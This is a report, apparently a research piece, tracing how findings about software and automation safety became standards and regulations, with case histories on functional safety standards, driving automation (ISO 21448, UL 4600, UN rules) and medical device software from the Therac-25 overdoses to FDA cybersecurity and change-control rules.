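The United States has the clearest date of legal recognition. Since 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to document that their equipment follows generally accepted good engineering practice. The rule doesn't name a standard for shutdown systems, but in March 2000, about four years after S84.01 came out, OSHA confirmed in a letter to ISA that the standard counted as such practice. Companies could still comply in another way, though they would have had to defend their choice to an inspector. ISA's history of the standard lists recognition by regulators around the world among its effects.

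IEC 61508 itself has no comparable date. Gofore (2025), a consultancy, notes that it isn't harmonised under any EU directive, so following it gives no presumption of conformity, though companies use it widely. Some standards derived from it are harmonised, including IEC 62061 for machinery. Otherwise, the force of IEC 61508 has come mostly from buyers. By the 2000s, exida and similar agencies were certifying equipment to the standard, which saved customers from analysing every product themselves. exida has an interest in describing these certificates as useful because it sells them, but they do reduce customers' work, and a supplier without one has more to explain to buyers.

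ISO 26262 also became binding mainly through contracts. Carmakers specify an automotive integrity level for a part and require the supplier to show that it has met the standard. Those contracts are private, so nobody can give a single date for when the standard became binding. Legal requirements came later and were less direct. UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, in force since January 2021, requires assessors of these systems to be competent in ISO 26262.

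There is therefore no single figure for how long the research on the limits of testing took to become an obligation. A supplier whose customer demanded certified software in 2001 had to act on the finding eight years after the 1993 papers, while a supplier with less demanding customers may never have had to.

### Machine learning under rules for conventional software

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has one line on AI in its tables of software techniques. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip company Analog Devices, summarises it as not recommended above SIL 1, and neither recommended nor discouraged at SIL 1. A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" after justifying it to the assessor. The entry is narrower than the summary suggests, because it covers only AI for fault correction, meaning software that reasons about faults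 while the system is running and corrects them. It was already in the 1998 edition, long before current machine learning, so it can hardly be a considered judgement on neural networks.

ISO and IEC published their first document on the subject, the technical report TR 5469, in January 2024. A technical report contains information and no requirements. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes:

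- Class I is technology that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards, such as a simple formula whose parameters an engineer has set by hand.
- Class II doesn't fully fit those standards, but additional methods can make up the difference.
- Class III has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

A second scale describes how the AI is used, from making decisions inside a safety function to being so well separated that it can't affect one. In the latter case, existing standards are enough, whatever the AI's class. One product can contain components from several classes. The code libraries that run a neural network may belong in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

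Much of the report's annex goes through the techniques in the 2010 tables one by one. Many of them, including interface testing and configuration management, carry over to AI without trouble. Most of the difficult ones depend on a precise specification. A developer is supposed to trace each safety requirement into the design, but for a requirement such as detecting every pedestrian on the road, someone first has to define all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair. Coding standards can apply to the libraries but hardly to the learned parameters, and formal proof is feasible only for parts of the system.

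Because testing couldn't establish very low failure rates for conventional software, the IEC standard relied on disciplined development from a specification. A neural network gets its behaviour from data, so disciplined development gives less assurance of what it will do. This pushes developers back towards statistical testing, where the limits calculated in 1993 still apply. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) calls the verification of machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications an open question.

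Some products can avoid this problem by having an AI controller run the process while a conventional safety system monitors it and intervenes at a fixed limit. Only the conventional system then needs a high SIL. This works well for a pressure vessel, where a single number separates safe from unsafe. It is much less useful when the danger is hard to recognise, and TR 5469 acknowledges that such supervision isn't always feasible.

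The requirements are supposed to come from a technical specification, TS 22440. The project for Part 1 entered the work programme on 6 May 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024). A separate record shows that an earlier, single-part TS 22440 project was marked as deleted on the same day (ISO/IEC, 2024). Timing the specification from its official start therefore leaves out the work done before the split. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). At least one vote on the document remained at that date.

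The third edition of IEC 61508 depends on TS 22440. Under the 2025 draft, Part 1 applies to Class I software, and to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It makes no provision for Class III software, except to note that integrity levels can still apply to the hardware it runs on. If the third edition is published before TS 22440, its rule for Class II will refer to a document that developers can't yet follow. IEC (2026) doesn't mention AI in its list of significant changes to the software part.

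For cars, ISO took a quicker route by publishing ISO/PAS 8800, an interim document on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024 (ISO, 2024). It contains requirements for conformity and a section on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems.

### Seventeen years between editions

IEC replaced the first edition of 61508 in April 2010, after a little over 11 years. Replacing the second edition is taking longer. A committee draft of the third edition went out for comment around the start of October 2022 (Ladkin, 2022, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*). The vote on the enquiry draft ran from February to May 2025, and the final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of publication, over four years after the committee draft.

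*Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems* (Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues, 2018) puts the usual gap between versions of safety standards at ten years and calls such long revision periods a serious problem. The researchers analysed a set of mining vehicles, including some that an operator could drive remotely, under the machinery standard IEC 62061. When they repeated the analysis with deliberate attacks included, they found hazards that the ordinary procedure had missed. A manufacturer could have certified the vehicles without considering those hazards. This is one case, and the researchers were testing their own method, but connected machinery was not new by then. The third edition of IEC 61508 requires developers to consider attacks in the hazard analysis and otherwise refers them to separate security standards, much as it does with AI.

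The lags below have different start and end points and shouldn't be averaged.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| IEC task group, September 1985 | IEC 61508, December 1998 | 13 years 3 months |
| Published account of the draft's main ideas, June 1990 | IEC 61508, December 1998 | 8 years 6 months |
| Limits of testing, 1988 circular or 1993 paper | IEC 61508, December 1998 | 10.5 or 6 years |
| ANSI/ISA S84.01, 1996 | OSHA's acceptance, March 2000 | About 4 years |
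| IEC 61508, December 1998 | Process version, 2003 | About 4 years |
| IEC 61508, December 1998 | Car version, November 2011 | 12 years 11 months |
| Second edition of IEC 61508, April 2010 | Third edition, expected early 2027 | Almost 17 years |
| TR 5469 on AI, January 2024 | TS 22440 | Unfinished after 2 years 3 months, in April 2026 |

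## Case history: driving automation that fails without a fault

IEC 61508 and its car version, ISO 26262, deal with control systems that stop behaving as their designers specified. A car that brakes or steers for itself can also injure someone while every part behaves as specified, because the specification was incomplete or a sensor was inadequate for the conditions. The safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings. ISO published its full SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022, more than ten years after ISO 26262.

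### A skateboarder who moves too fast

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the interim document that preceded the standard, includes an example involving a person on a skateboard. The car's software labels the person a pedestrian, but then rejects the detection because the speed is implausible for a pedestrian. Suppose the designers added that check to filter out false readings, and the skateboarder is crossing the road at 25 km/h. The car doesn't brake, even though the camera took a clear picture, the computer ran without error and the program followed its instructions.

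An engineer looking for faults would ask what happens if the camera fails, the memory corrupts a value or the program departs from its specification. The engineer would not find the skateboarder problem by asking these questions. Adding a second computer that runs the same program, a common protection against faults, wouldn't help either, because it would reject the same detection. ISO's remedy is a separate braking system with its own sensing and processing.

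Deleting the speed check could also be dangerous, because the car would react to more false readings and might brake unnecessarily. In another of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes, and the vehicle behind may run into it. The designers have to decide how often the car may brake unnecessarily and how often it may fail to brake, and a list of faults doesn't help them decide.

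ISO (2022) accepts that a design mistake such as a bad speed check could be read as a systematic fault, which functional safety already covers. It still treats such mistakes separately from functional safety, because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals only with departures from it. The committee chose this limit deliberately, though it did not necessarily know how much harm the omission could lead to. Martin, Tschabuschnig, Bridal and colleagues (2017), in *Functional Safety of Automated Driving Systems*, quote ISO 26262 as stating that it "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems.

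### The split from ISO 26262

Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues (2015) argued in *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* that ISO 26262 needed amending, because nobody can fully define the task of driving and this makes it harder to show that a list of safety requirements is complete. ISO was already about to revise the standard. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says the gap was recognized during that revision, between 2016 and 2018, and Automotive IQ's *SOTIF* traces the new standard to a sub-group working on the revision.

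The sub-group's text was originally planned as Part 14 of ISO 26262. According to Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*, the committee split it off because it was delaying the other parts. Yoshida (2019), in *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*, quotes Kurt Shuler of the chip-design company Arteris as calling the decision a "close vote", with sceptics questioning the need for a separate standard.

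A working draft under the new number existed by 24 February 2017. ISO published it as a publicly available specification (PAS) in January 2019, a month after the second edition of ISO 26262. ISO must turn a PAS into a full standard within six years or withdraw it, according to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022).

In *Development of the ISO 21448*, Schnellbach and Griessnig (2019) expected the full standard to take another three years. Voting on the enquiry draft ran from 20 January to 14 April 2021 (ISO, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2021). Chaussis (2021), a safety expert at Renault, expected publication in the first quarter of 2022 despite the pandemic. The standard came out on 30 June 2022, about four months after the due date in the project record. Counting from the 2017 working draft, the PAS took almost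 two years and the full standard took five years and four months.

The two documents differ in scope as well as status. SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request, and at Level 4, the car needs no driver within set conditions. ISO wrote the PAS mainly for Levels 1 and 2 and warned that higher levels might need additional measures. The 2022 standard covers Levels 1 to 5 and adds monitoring of cars in use. If measured by ISO documents, the lag from research to standard is therefore at least three years longer for driverless cars than for driver assistance.

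Road vehicle standards as a group cite almost no scientific papers, but ISO 21448 is an exception. Its bibliography has more than fifty entries, including papers from 2017 on uncertainty in computer vision and a 1997 paper by Bev Littlewood and David Wright on when to stop testing safety-critical software. The dates show that the committee drew on machine learning research only five years old, though the age of a reference doesn't measure how long research takes to enter a standard.

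A second edition is under way. DIN's *Road vehicles* gives 14 October 2025 as the project's start date. If the work takes three years, the second edition will come out a little over six years after the first.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| Scenario | Example | What the developers do |
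|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | A pedestrian walks across in daylight | Keep it safe when the design changes |
| Known, hazardous | The skateboarder, after someone has thought of the case | Estimate the risk, then improve the function or restrict its use |
| Unknown, hazardous | The skateboarder, before anyone has thought of the case | Search for it by analysis, simulation and long road tests |
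| Unknown, not hazardous | A harmless situation that nobody has listed | Nothing |

A restriction can be simple. An automatic parking system may hit something if a large object sticks out of the boot, so the manufacturer can allow automatic parking only when the boot is closed.

Finding unknown hazards is harder, and the PAS recommends combining two approaches. Engineers can start with a known weakness, such as a camera facing a low sun or an ultrasonic sensor pointed at a heavy woollen coat, and ask where it would create a hazard. They can also start with road conditions and foreseeable misuse, and ask which weaknesses these would expose. Each hazard they find moves into the known group. They try to shrink the unknown group as far as an acceptable level of effort allows, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

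The manufacturer mostly decides what is acceptable. It can derive a target from accident statistics or from similar systems already on the road. One principle in the PAS requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones, which lets a manufacturer offset an increase in one risk with a reduction in another. A further condition covers individual situations, so a car that always brakes hard at one particular structure can be unacceptable even though most of the fleet never passes it.

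Even for a company that chose to follow the PAS, only eight short statements of objectives were mandatory. The company could claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it had achieved each one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) counts nine normative clauses in the full standard, which now include field monitoring. This flexibility suits a young technology, but two manufacturers can both comply while accepting quite different risks.

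Nobody has settled on a way to show that the search for unknown hazards has gone far enough. In September 2025 a researcher from Tsinghua University told a UN working party that unknown scenarios persist even after extensive testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *SOTIF and ADS Driving Safety Evaluations* (2025). The researcher proposed an index to measure how complete the search is, with levels that would tighten over time, as vehicle emission limits have.

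### How many test miles a safety claim needs

Driving until the unknown hazards show up is the obvious method. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far test cars would have to go. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The arithmetic is the same as in the 1993 argument about software, with miles in place of hours, so showing with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than a human driver takes a run without any deaths of

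3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Testers would need to observe about 96 deaths to measure a death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, because the relative uncertainty of a count of k events is roughly 1.96/√k. At the rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Time for 100 cars | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
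| No worse than human drivers, with no such event in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years | 3.9 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 125 million |
| Better than human drivers, if the car is 20% better | 11 billion | 500 years | 161 million |

The times are for cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. In the last row, the test also has a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't show, before a car is released, that its death and injury rates are low enough.

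The calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car at the start. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, calls this unrealistic because no company would develop a vehicle without precautions. It is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose, for simplicity, that a car is either twice as safe as a human driver or three times as dangerous. Engineers who are 90% confident that it is the safe kind can be over 99% confident after 100 million miles without a death. If they start at 50%, the same miles bring them to only about 94%. The example shows why the earlier engineering work matters so much, though the post still concludes that strong claims are hard to prove.

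Fleets have also grown. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, announced in July 2025 that its cars had covered 100 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to compare injury rates usefully, but passengers and other road users bore the risk while the evidence accumulated, and the software changed during that time.

### The crashes of 2016 and 2018

In May 2016, a month after RAND published Kalra and Paddock's report, a Tesla drove under a lorry trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing its driver. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, was switched on. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect, partly because Tesla hadn't designed the automatic braking for crossing traffic. The crash was a typical SOTIF case because it happened without a fault in the equipment.

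The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but can't order anyone to act. In September 2017, it recommended that manufacturers stop drivers from using driving automation outside the conditions it was designed for, and find better ways to detect whether a driver is paying attention.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it couldn't predict her path. The design didn't account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. The human operator was looking at a phone. In November 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require safety self-assessments from companies testing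 automated cars, and that Arizona require companies to apply before testing. Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. In its 2020 report on that crash, the NTSB repeated its 2017 recommendations to Tesla.

Work on SOTIF began before the crashes. Bergenhem and colleagues asked for changes to ISO 26262 in 2015. Automotive IQ quotes experts from Volvo and a Swedish research institute discussing "the SOTIF initiative", and the quotation appears to come from the same 2015 paper. If so, the initiative had a name before the Williston crash.

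Whether the crashes sped up the work is less clear. The separate draft of February 2017 appeared nine months after the Williston crash but seven months before the NTSB's report. The vote on a separate standard was close, so a recent death might have changed a few minds. But the reported reason for the split was the delay to ISO 26262, and after the Tempe crash the full standard came out later than planned. Given these dates, the crashes could have sped up the work by a few months, but probably not by years.

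They may have influenced the content more. The 2022 standard includes an example in which a Level 2 motorway system's driver-monitoring camera fails to detect an inattentive driver. That resembles the NTSB's concern about Williston, although the 2019 PAS had already listed inattention at Level 2 as foreseeable misuse.

American regulators responded by other means. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 systems. In December 2023, under pressure from the agency, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. The recall came over six years after the NTSB recommended better checks, and it was made under defect law rather than a standard.

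### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL, an American standards and testing organisation, addressed driverless cars while ISO was still focused on driver assistance. It published the first edition of UL 4600, its standard for evaluating autonomous products, in April 2020, more than two years before ISO 21448 covered the same levels of automation. New editions followed in March 2022 and March 2023.

UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It lists topics the argument must address but doesn't prescribe a design or a number of test miles. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) found two practical weaknesses in the draft. The draft matched only some clauses of ISO 26262, and it didn't define a precise set of documents for developers to produce. Suppliers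 who had organised their work around ISO 26262 would have to fill those gaps themselves.

UL probably moved quickly partly because a small group led by Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, prepared a substantial draft before the wider panel began its work. As with ISO's averages, the official project looks shorter because it doesn't include the time spent on that draft. UL also didn't need national bodies from many countries to agree.

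ISO/PAS 8800, the interim document on AI in road vehicles from December 2024, is narrower than UL 4600, which covers the whole autonomous product. It covers the AI components inside a vehicle, including their training data, testing and safety argument. ISO 21448 already covered the shortcomings of AI algorithms, and its 2019 predecessor had an annex on training, so ISO/PAS 8800 adds detail on a problem the committee had recognised almost six years earlier. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, so it leaves adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network misclassify them, to other documents.

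### When manufacturers had to act

Before 2021, European type approval, in which authorities approve a vehicle design for sale, covered these systems mainly through general rules on complex electronics. In the mailing-list exchange *a public beta phase*, Ellims (2016) quotes David Ward as saying that UN rules on brakes and steering required a high-level demonstration of functional safety, but that ISO 26262 wasn't a regulatory requirement.

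ISO and the UN regulators were in regular contact from early on. An ISO expert presented the new PAS to the UN working party on automated vehicles at its January–February 2019 meeting. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Safety of The Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (2019), the members discussed the minimum acceptable level of safety and noted that ISO's work was converging with their own.

The rule that followed, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to address hazards that arise without a fault. Its assessors must know ISO/PAS 21448 as well as ISO 26262. The regulation took effect 17 months before the full standard, ISO 21448, came out. At first the regulation covered only Level 3 driving at up to 60 km/h on motorway-type roads.

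Other kinds of automation had to wait longer:

| Automation covered | Rule | In force | Time after the PAS of January 2019 | Time after the standard of June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 lane keeping | UN Regulation 157 | January 2021 | 2 years | 17 months earlier |
| Fully automated vehicles in the EU, at first in small series | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | September 2022 | 3 years 8 months | 3 months |
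| Level 2 assistance | UN Regulation 171 | September 2024 | 5 years 8 months | 2 years 3 months |
| Automated driving systems generally, including driverless ones | UN Regulation 185 | End of January 2027 at the earliest | 8 years | 4 years 7 months |

Waiting for ISO doesn't easily explain why UN regulators wrote a rule for Level 3 before one for Level 2. Level 2 was the main subject of the 2019 document and the kind of automation involved at Williston, yet a dedicated UN rule for it came more than eight years after that crash. The Level 3 rule came when few such cars existed. One explanation is that the law already tolerated Level 2 systems because the driver remained responsible, while manufacturers needed a new rule before they could sell Level 3 cars in Europe, and so had a reason to help finish it quickly.

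The problem of test miles also arises under the EU regulation, which gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Demonstrating this with road tests alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 30 million hours without a death, the equivalent of 100 cars driving nonstop for 34 years. The regulation therefore combines road tests with simulation, track tests and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

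The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the text of the wider rule on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rule uses a safety case, as UL 4600 does, and requires a safety management system. It came a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Older rules also needed changes because many assume a human driver. By June 2026, expert groups had proposed 92 amendments across 88 existing regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

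This rule is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation on 30 July 2026. It will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object, and individual countries can still decline to apply it.

The United States isn't part of that agreement, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The UN forum prepared a parallel text for countries like it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes this text as requiring a safety management system, several kinds of testing, a safety case and monitoring after sale. A country that votes for such a text has to start its own rulemaking but has no deadline for finishing it, so there is no set date by which American manufacturers must comply.

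## Case history: medical software from the Therac-25 to learning devices

Factories and carmakers adopted functional safety standards mostly because customers or approval authorities expected them to, and many of the dates are private. Medical devices are easier to follow because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep them off the market and publishes the dates of its rules. Since the 1980s, three findings about software have entered those rules, the first from a series of radiation overdoses.

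### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine built by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. Eleven hospitals in the United States and Canada had one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died of the effects.

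*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from FDA documents and lawsuits. In Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. Within eight seconds, she moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, but because of a programming mistake it checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. As a result, one part of the program moved the equipment into position for electrons while another kept the settings for X-rays.

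The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the error and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction, which led to a second fatal dose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they found that the fault depended on how fast she typed.

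The overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. Before each treatment, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times, adding one to a stored number on each pass. The program checked the position of the equipment only when that number wasn't zero. The number occupied one byte, which can't hold more than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of those passes.

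Hardware safeguards could have kept both mistakes from hurting anyone. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault as the machine in Tyler, but its independent hardware circuits kept the beam off. A physicist in Chicago found the fault after noticing that the machine's fuses blew whenever a new class of students began using it. AECL left most such protection out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and, without justification, put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹.

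Leveson and Turner concluded in 1993 that fixing individual bugs would never make such a machine safe, because there would always be another bug. Designers had to make the whole system safe despite errors in its software. Edward Miller, an FDA official, had already written in 1987 that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on precise timing, so designers had to keep failures from becoming catastrophic. That makes 1987 a better starting date than 1993, although one could argue for an earlier date because the American Association of Physicists in Medicine had set up a group on computers in radiotherapy in 1979.

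### Eleven years to a design rule

FDA dealt with the machine itself fairly quickly. It declared the Therac-25 defective on 2 May 1986, three weeks after the second Tyler accident, and AECL issued its final correction plan, which included an independent hardware shutdown, in July 1987. FDA and AECL spent most of the time in between exchanging letters about incomplete plans, and the Yakima patient received his overdose during that exchange. In March 1987 AECL, its customers and the regulators agreed on a course of action at a one-day meeting.

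That plan bound only one company. FDA had no comparable power over the design of devices in general, because its 1978 quality regulation covered only how companies made, packed, stored and installed them. The preamble to FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP); Final Rule* (1996) cites a study of recalls between 1983 and 1989 that traced about 44% of the quality problems to design. It also cites a later study that attributed over 90% of software-related failures to design errors, generally a failure to validate the software before production. According to FDA, Congress was alarmed, asked the agency what powers it needed, and granted them in a law of November 1990.

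FDA then took three years to propose a rule and almost three more to finish it. About 280 individuals and groups commented on the proposal, and about 175 on a revised draft. FDA published the final rule on 7 October 1996. It took effect on 1 June 1997, but FDA waited another year to enforce the part on design. Since then, manufacturers have had to plan, review and validate their designs, including any software, and check every design change before introducing it. FDA had made a similar demand of AECL in December 1986, when it told the company to repeat its tests after each software change.

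Enforcement began about 11 years after Miller's paper, and seven and a half of those years came after Congress had acted. Counting from Leveson and Turner's article gives less than five years, which is misleading because the law was already almost three years old when the article appeared. The Therac-25 may not have been decisive, since FDA justified the rule with recalls of devices ranging from pacemakers to patient lifts.

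The 1996 rule required risk analysis only "where appropriate". A specific duty to manage risk took effect on 2 February 2026, when FDA made the international quality standard ISO 13485 part of US law, according to its *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). FDA adopted the 2016 edition, which was already ten years old.

### What IEC 62304 requires

IEC published some requirements for programmable medical equipment in 1996, as a supplement to its general standard for electrical medical devices. The first edition of IEC 62304 (IEC, 2006), a full standard for developing and maintaining medical software, followed on 9 May 2006. The standard classifies software by the harm a failure could cause.

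| Class | Worst outcome of a software failure | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | A development plan, written requirements, version control, a way to handle reported problems and, since 2015, tests of the complete software |
| B | Minor injury | All of the above, plus a documented architecture, checks on each unit, tests of the units working together, and an analysis of how the software could contribute to a hazard |
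| C | Death or serious injury | All of the above, plus a detailed design for each unit and further checks on points such as event order and memory overflow |

When classifying software, the manufacturer must assume that it will fail, so a probability like AECL's 10⁻¹¹ can't justify a low class. Protection outside the software can. Under the 2015 wording, the Therac-20's software might have qualified for a lower class because of the machine's hardware circuits, while the Therac-25's would have been in Class C.

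The class C checks cover both known Therac-25 faults almost exactly, since the Tyler fault was an error in the order of events and the Yakima fault was an overflow. But IEC 62304 is a standard for software processes, and much of what went wrong was outside those processes.

| Problem with the Therac-25 | Where the requirement is now |
|---|---|
| Corrections missed during set-up, and a counter that returned to zero | IEC 62304, Class C |
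| Old code reused in a machine with less hardware protection | IEC 62304 on existing software, together with ISO 14971 |
| Software errors left out of the safety analysis | ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 |
| No independent hardware to stop the beam | ISO 14971 |
| Cryptic error messages and an easy "proceed" key | IEC 62366 on usability |
| Hospitals unaware of accidents elsewhere | Reporting laws, which the US extended to hospitals in 1990 |

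ISO 14971 is the standard for managing the risks of a medical device as a whole. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, reduces them and decides whether what remains is acceptable. It should prefer a safer design to a protective device, and a protective device to a warning. This order of preference is the most important lesson of the Therac-25, but ISO 14971 leaves its application to the manufacturer's judgement rather than requiring hardware interlocks on dangerous machines. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

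FDA recognises IEC 62304 as a standard, and the EU cited the 2006 edition as a harmonised standard under its former device directives. According to the Johner Institute, a German medical device consultancy, the 2015 amendment, which improved the rules for choosing a class, isn't harmonised, but the amended text is the state of the art. A European manufacturer that follows the amended text therefore has a good argument that it meets EU requirements, but no presumption of conformity.

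### The missing second edition

IEC and ISO have already failed once to replace the 2006 edition. National bodies voted on one draft between October and December 2019 (IEC, 2019) and on another between January and March 2021 (IEC, *Health software*, 2021). The committee withdrew the project around the end of 2021. A member of the drafting committee told Jama Software in an interview that the project had stalled because the main interested parties couldn't agree.

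A new project produced a committee draft in 2025, which drew almost 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the working group would issue a second committee draft. IEC forecasts publication in October 2028, but the institute didn't expect a final draft until that year, so publication may slip to 2029, 23 years after the first edition. The old text remains in use. In February 2026 the German standards body began correcting a table entry in its version, according to DIN's *Medical device software* (2026).

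NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) explains that the 2025 draft replaced the three classes with two levels, the upper one combining B and C. Some members of the German committee are already discussing how manufacturers could keep the old distinction within the upper level. Evidently, the standard is still hard to revise after twenty years of use. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, the July 2026 working draft covers AI only in a guidance annex, which adds no mandatory requirements. If so, the second edition would not require anyone to do anything specific about AI, even if it were published on time.

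### From a hacked defibrillator to a legal duty

The Therac-25 failed by accident, but in May 2008 Daniel Halperin and colleagues showed that someone could also make a medical device fail deliberately. They studied an implantable defibrillator, which gives the heart an electric shock when it beats dangerously, and recorded the radio signals between the implant and the equipment doctors use to program it. They could then send their own signals to read the patient's data, switch off treatment and trigger a shock that can itself cause a dangerous heart rhythm. They did this at very short range and on a device outside the body.

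Researchers later attacked an insulin pump, and three members of Congress asked for an inquiry, according to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Medical Devices* (2012). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined FDA's 2001 and 2006 reviews of two devices with known vulnerabilities. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2012) found that FDA had considered accidental interference but not deliberate attack. FDA said that until recently it hadn't considered such attacks realistic.

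FDA had good reasons to be cautious about security rules. It knew of no real attack on a patient, and experts told GAO that security measures could drain an implant's battery. Replacing a battery early can mean another operation, so a hasty rule might have done more harm than the attacks it prevented. But FDA needed to weigh the risk of attacks against the risk of the security measures, and its reviews had considered only one of the two.

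FDA issued draft guidance in June 2013, nine months after GAO publicly released its report. It issued the final version, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, on 2 October 2014, six years and five months after the defibrillator paper. The guidance was advisory, so manufacturers could legally depart from it.

The legal duty came with a spending act signed on 29 December 2022. As FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains, anyone applying to sell a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack must now do three things:

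- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide updates;
- list the software components, including open-source and commercial ones.

The duty has applied to new applications since 29 March 2023, 14 years and 10 months after the defibrillator paper. FDA was more lenient with incomplete applications until October 2023. A device already on the market is exempt until its manufacturer makes a change that needs FDA review, so some hospitals will own exempt equipment for years.

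The final step took only 90 days. SC Media reported that the law gave FDA powers it had long wanted and took its requirements from an earlier bill, the PATCH Act. By 2022 FDA also had years of experience with its own guidance, so manufacturers were already familiar with much of what the law required. This may explain why Congress could allow so little time.

### Software that changes after approval

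The FDA's usual system is designed for products that change little after they go on sale. A manufacturer generally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This suits a hip implant better than a program that its developers want to retrain every few months. Without some other arrangement, the developers must either apply repeatedly or leave patients with an older and possibly worse version.

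In an April 2019 discussion paper, FDA proposed a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and FDA reviews them along with the original device. Innolitics' *2024 Draft FDA Guidance* (2024), a consultancy's copy of an FDA document, traces the term to that paper. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three parts: the changes; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their effects.

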